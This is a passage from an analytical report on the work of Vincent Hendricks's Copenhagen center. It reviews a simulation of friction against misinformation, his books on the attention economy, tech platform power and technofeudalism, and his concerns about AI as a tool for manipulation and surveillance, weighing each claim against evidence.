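Friction is a design feature that makes sharing or liking a post slightly harder, such as a prompt or a short quiz. Its attraction is that a platform can apply it to everyone without first working out which accounts are fake or which posts are false. Jahn and colleagues studied it in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple simulated individuals follow rules. It runs as follows:

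1. A thousand simulated users follow one another in a network with a few very popular accounts. Each user sees the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow.
2. Every post has a score for quality and a separate score for engagement, which is how attractive it looks. Both lie between 0 and 1, low scores are more common, and neither score predicts the other.
3. On each turn, a user writes a new post half the time and otherwise tries to reshare one.
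4. With a probability set by the researchers, friction stops the reshare.
5. Users whom friction has never stopped choose what to reshare by engagement. Those whom it has stopped before may have learned from it. With a second probability, also set by the researchers, they choose by quality instead.
6. The run ends when the average quality of the posts in users' feeds settles down.

The researchers ran each of 813 combinations of friction and learning 50 times. In the 2023 preprint, friction without learning reduced the number of reshared posts but left their average quality unchanged, because the prompts stopped good and bad posts alike. When friction stopped 10% of attempted reshares and users always applied what they had learned, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47. When users applied it half the time, quality reached about 0.41. More friction brought no further gain,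 because it also stopped users who had learned to choose well.

*A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), the published version, keeps these conclusions. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues call the simulations preliminary and present the article mainly as a proposal for a field experiment.

Most of the improvement follows from the assumption about learning. New posts in the model have an average quality of 1/3. A user who picks from a long list of them by engagement will reshare posts of the same average quality, while one who picks in proportion to quality will reshare posts that average 1/2. Once the researchers assume that a prompt turns the first kind of user into the second, quality has to rise. Beyond this, the simulation estimates how far the improvement spreads through a network and indicates that too much friction wastes it.

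The finding that a little friction is enough also depends on how long users remember what the prompts teach them. At 10% friction, simulated users see their first prompt after an average of ten attempted reshares, and from then on their chance of choosing by quality never declines. If real users forgot the lesson within a week, they would need more prompts. Even in the best case, popularity followed quality only loosely, scoring 0.139 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the best posts are always the most popular.

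The main question is therefore whether a quiz can teach people to choose better posts, and only an experiment with real users can answer it. Jahn and colleagues propose to show randomly chosen users short quizzes about a platform's rules, such as how it defines misinformation, and to compare their likes and shares with those of a control group. In November 2025 the University of Copenhagen still described this trial as the next step. Independent researchers cannot change how a real platform works, and if they simulate one, they must decide which posts to show. They could use participants' own feeds, which are realistic but may contain little misinformation. A feed they put together themselves is easier to measure but more artificial.

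The preprint cites some evidence for the idea from other groups' experiments, in which people shared fewer false headlines after explaining why a headline was true or false, or after a reminder to think about accuracy. But those prompts directed attention to whether news was true, whereas the questions in the center's quiz would be about a platform's rules.

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, are enthusiastic about friction in general but more doubtful about prompts aimed at individuals. Their review found that such prompts often change behavior in experiments but work less reliably across a whole platform. Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, greatly reduced sharing by individuals but appeared too late to make much difference to how far the posts spread. The researchers see more promise in limits built into the system, such as WhatsApp's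 cap on forwarding messages, which do not depend on users learning anything.

They also describe a case where friction aimed at individuals seems to have worked. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, replaced an open text box for reporting suspicious people with a series of questions, and rejected reports that described a person only by race. The company said that racial profiling fell by 75% and the number of users who gave up partway through a report rose by 50%, but it never published the study. Nextdoor's questions were about the report the user was writing, unlike a general quiz about platform rules.

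## What has the center told the public about platforms, misinformation and AI?

In 2016 Hendricks mainly warned people about one another. In the subtitle of his book *Spræng boblen* ("burst the bubble"), he promises to help readers keep their reason in an unreasonable world. The University of Copenhagen's *Prof. Vincent F. Hendricks interviewed in Kristeligt Dagblad* (2016) links to two newspaper interviews he gave when the book came out. In the headline of one, he complains that never have so many people had opinions about so much they do not understand. Ten years later, he mainly criticizes the companies that own the platforms where those people talk, and their alliance with the American government.

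### A market for attention

The change began with a book about fake news. In *Reality Lost*, Hendricks and Vestergaard (2019) ask how a democracy can become post-factual, which Vestergaard also studied for his doctorate. They argue that attention can be turned into money, power and influence, and that people sometimes compete for it at the expense of facts. The book is a translation of their Danish *Fake News* (2017). It is free to download, and the Directory of Open Access Books (2021) lists the Carlsberg Foundation and the university as its funders.

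Hendricks set out the reasoning in a lecture at the university's annual celebration, and the website Hippo Reads published the lecture. He starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. When information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce. People cannot save attention for later, and attention they give to one thing is unavailable for another. A few sites and people receive most of it. Hendricks says that 95% of online traffic goes to Facebook, Google, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. He gives no source, and the figure is too high for the internet as a whole, since video services such as Netflix account for a large share of traffic.

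Platforms use information to attract attention, which they sell to advertisers, their real customers. A story is therefore worth as much as the attention it draws, whether or not it is true. This gives people a reason to produce striking falsehoods, and Hendricks lists three motives: amusement, political power and advertising income.

Hendricks then asks why the market does not get rid of bad stories by itself. He compares fake news to subprime loans, the risky American mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. Many economists had believed that unregulated markets would weed out poor products. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, later admitted he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Hendricks does not expect an unregulated news market to weed out bad stories either.

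The comparison understates one problem with the news market, because banks that held bad loans eventually lost money, whereas people who pass on a false story usually lose nothing. But the comparison also depends on how common misinformation is, since subprime loans did so much damage only because banks held so many of them. Hendricks gives figures for how much people post online, but not for how much of it is false or how many people believe it.

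Researchers in the United States have measured part of this, and their results are less alarming. In *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019), Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of the users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. In *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* (2020), Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of what Americans read, watched and listened to each day.

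These studies count material from sites known for publishing false stories, so they miss a politician's false statement in an ordinary newspaper. Even a small group of heavy readers of those sites can matter in politics. The studies are strong evidence against Hendricks and Vestergaard's picture of media "flooded" with fake news and conspiracy theories, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that competition for attention distorts politics. That can happen without any false stories, as it did with Denmark's jewelry law.

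### Who decides what is true?

*The Ministry of Truth* (Hendricks and Mehlsen, 2022), named after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*, argues that platforms control facts, feelings and stories so thoroughly that they have become the "de facto arbiters of truth." Its examples are influencers, fake news and conspiracy theories about covid. Hendricks and Mehlsen call on citizens, educators and politicians to stop the large technology companies from becoming part of society's critical infrastructure. They hope for a more democratic internet in which people have more control over their own choices. Ethan Zuckerman, an American researcher who studies alternatives to commercial platforms, interviewed them about the book for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure.

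Platforms decide what to remove and what to show first. This gives them great power over what people see but much less over what people believe, so they are not arbiters of truth. For example, Facebook and other platforms removed or labeled many covid conspiracy stories, but millions of people believed them anyway.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a better example of what worries Hendricks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Fox News in 2020 that Facebook should not be "the arbiter of truth." In January 2021 Meta banned Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. Four years later, with Trump about to return to office, Zuckerberg announced that users' notes would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States. Hendricks regards the looser rules as private censorship too. If strict and loose moderation both count as control, almost nothing a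 platform does could disprove the thesis. A narrower claim still holds, that one executive can change the rules of debate for billions of people who have no vote on them.

### Oil and water

Hendricks developed this criticism in *Olie og vand* ("Oil and Water," 2026), a short e-book of six articles from the Danish political magazine *Ræson*. He wrote two alone and four with Mikkel Møller-Sørensen, a Copenhagen Business School student with a degree in philosophy. They argue that the aim of democracy is to balance each person's autonomy against the common good, while the technology industry wants to control the infrastructure people depend on. They think these aims conflict no matter who runs the companies.

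They trace the industry's power to the financial crisis. Central banks cut interest rates almost to zero, so young companies could borrow cheaply. Facebook and its competitors used the money to win users' time, which attracted more investors, and governments barely regulated them. The industry's owners then acquired much of the public sphere. Jeff Bezos of Amazon bought *The Washington Post* in 2013 and stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and used it to campaign for Trump.

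Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen describe social media as one strand in a ball of yarn that also includes banking, health, water supply and defense. Governments treat these as separate sectors, but the tech companies see one connected system and compete to own as much of it as they can. The most striking example in the book is Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Ukraine's army relied on it after the Russian invasion, and in 2022 Musk refused to let the army use it over Crimea, which reportedly prevented an attack on the Russian fleet.

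Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen call this system "technofeudalism", a term they take from Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister. He argues that a few companies own the digital infrastructure as lords once owned land. Smaller businesses pay them rent, and users supply data and attention for nothing, like peasants working the lord's fields. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen agree with him that capitalism is dead or dying, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. They say the large technology companies are investing about as much in AI infrastructure in 2026 as Sweden produces in a year, each hoping to beat the others. Borrowing, investing and competing on that scale is ordinary capitalist behavior, even if the winner ends up with a monopoly.

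In an article he wrote alone in February 2026, Hendricks proposes that democracies and autocracies differ in "the price of blood", meaning how much a state is prepared to spend on each person's life and freedom. He says democracies follow Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as means, which requires spending on courts, a free press, education and slow negotiation, an expense autocracies avoid.

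He then applies the same test to platforms, with data in place of blood. Moderation, privacy and data protection all cost money, so a platform earns more when it spends less on each user. Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act raise these costs, which is why the companies fight them. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to its data. That access would help anyone repeating the center's study of Twitter likes.

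The argument explains the companies' lobbying well but is less convincing as a definition of democracy, since a rich autocracy can spend heavily on its citizens' health and safety without letting them vote. Hendricks could answer that autonomy is part of the price, but then his definition already includes the political rights it is supposed to explain.

In the same article, he writes that science has shown friction works against misinformation. This claim goes well beyond the center's own findings, which come only from simulations.

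Several other claims in the book are inaccurate. Hendricks writes that Zuckerberg abolished all content moderation in the United States, but Meta continued to remove illegal and seriously harmful material after it ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed many rules. He also writes that Musk fired Jack Dorsey as head of Twitter, but Dorsey had resigned the year before the takeover. The book dates Musk's boast about overthrowing governments to 2023, but he made it in 2020. Only the mistake about Meta affects the book's argument.

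The book also has good evidence that governments can still overrule the companies. In 2024 Brazil's supreme court ordered X to remove accounts that spread misinformation, and Musk's companies defied the court for weeks before giving in. American law forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the app's US business. Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 ban. Musk came out weaker when he and Trump fell out in 2025.

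In these cases, the companies look more like very rich subjects than feudal lords. The cases also support Hendricks's fear, expressed at the end of his February article, that a company and a government with the same interests can together keep users cheap. A court or regulator can restrain a company, but this is much harder when the government is on the company's side.

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen pay particular attention to the Dark Enlightenment, a movement associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. Its followers reject political equality and want a competent elite to run the state like a company, under a chief executive. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen consider the movement marginal, but write that Vice President J.D. Vance and the investor Peter Thiel regularly refer to Yarvin's ideas.

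Their remedies are mostly institutions that democracies already have, such as independent courts, free media and elections. They also welcome Europe's attempts to set age limits on social platforms and to build infrastructure that American companies do not control. They spend 50 pages on the industry's speed and wealth, but their call to "mobilize" in response lacks substance. They do not work out who should build the infrastructure, what it would cost or why users would switch.

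### What Hendricks says about AI

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen discuss AI most fully in the last article of the book, which *Ræson* first published on March 12, 2026. They accept that AI has considerable potential for research, efficiency and innovation, but they worry about what people will do with it.

The first is manipulation. Political campaigns can use language models and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) to mass-produce messages and target individual voters more precisely than ever before. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen expect this to weaken trust in the media and in political institutions, but give no example of an election in which it has done so. If attention is scarce, as Hendricks's own theory holds, the new messages will compete with the old ones for the same limited time, and most will go unread. To have much effect, AI would have to make messages more persuasive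 or better targeted, and the article offers no evidence on either.

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen write that a handful of companies control the most advanced systems and the data behind them, so citizens have little insight into decisions that may affect them. When an authority relies on an algorithm, they add, it can become unclear who is responsible for errors and bias. They also warn that facial recognition and predictive policing, which tries to forecast crimes, could help governments control people. They think democracies are at risk too, and quote a Danish justice minister, Nick Hækkerup, who argued in 2019 that surveillance increases freedom because it makes society safer.

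They also expect AI to become the preferred way to rate people as borrowers, patients, voters and customers. Almost any data can help predict how reliable or profitable a person will be, and the raters may take race, religion or social class into account. This worry is more specific than the one about manipulation and easier to investigate, because a researcher could compare the scores a system gives to similar people from different groups.

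The book contains almost nothing about advanced AI itself. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen do not discuss superintelligence, the possibility of losing control of AI systems, or how to make such systems safe. They treat AI throughout as a tool used by companies and governments. This follows from their interest in who owns the infrastructure, but it leaves out any danger that would remain if the owners were well-meaning and democratically accountable.

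### Books, broadcasts and the classroom

Hendricks returns to the faults of individuals in his recent academic books. *Whataboutmeism* (2025), *Sucker Nation* (2026) and *Nobody Cares* (2026) form a trilogy called *Zero-Sum Empire*, which begins with egoism and ends with mass indifference. The first book draws on game theory, behavioral economics and moral philosophy. The second is about "trading wits for vanity", which is much like the trade in likes he described earlier.

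According to his University of Copenhagen profile, he has hosted the debate series *Kontrovers* on the Danish public channel DR2, a radio program about nonfiction on P1, and *#Nethaderne* ("the internet haters"), a documentary series on TV3. In November 2016 he received the Rosenkjær Prize, which the broadcaster DR gives to people who explain difficult subjects well to the public.

The center has also published for general readers. The collection Mehlsen and Hendricks edited on likes and fake news came out in March 2019. Hendricks has since written a book with Bjarke M. Jensen about what schools are for (2024) and a children's book of philosophical stories with Zakiya Ajmi (2026). In April 2025 he talked for two hours on a Danish podcast about attention, herd mentality and technology companies. The podcast's description (University of Copenhagen, *PåskeSpecial med Vincent F. Hendricks*, 2025)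 calls him the center's former head, but his profile still lists him as its head.

Other researchers at the same university think the public alarm about social media has gone too far. In December 2024 the newspaper *Politiken* published a debate article based on a conference called "Weapons of Mass Distraction." SODAS's *DISTRACT conference in the news* (2025) reports that the article covered the lack of scientific evidence for social media's supposed harm to young people. The headline described "fear influencers" as creating unnecessary panic. The dispute is about young people's well-being, so it does not directly answer Hendricks's claims about democracy. But it concerns the same question of whether one can conclude that platforms cause a particular harm from the fact that they compete for attention.

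In an interview that the Danish political magazine *Ræson* published on April 25, 2026, Hendricks argued that "we" had fallen into Big Tech's trap and forgotten the most important question. In mid-May the interview topped the magazine's list of the most-read articles of the past month, ahead of several about the war in Ukraine. The list does not include reader numbers, and popularity with the magazine's readers is weak evidence of influence on policy. The European laws he defends were already in force by then, and he mostly asks politicians to enforce them.
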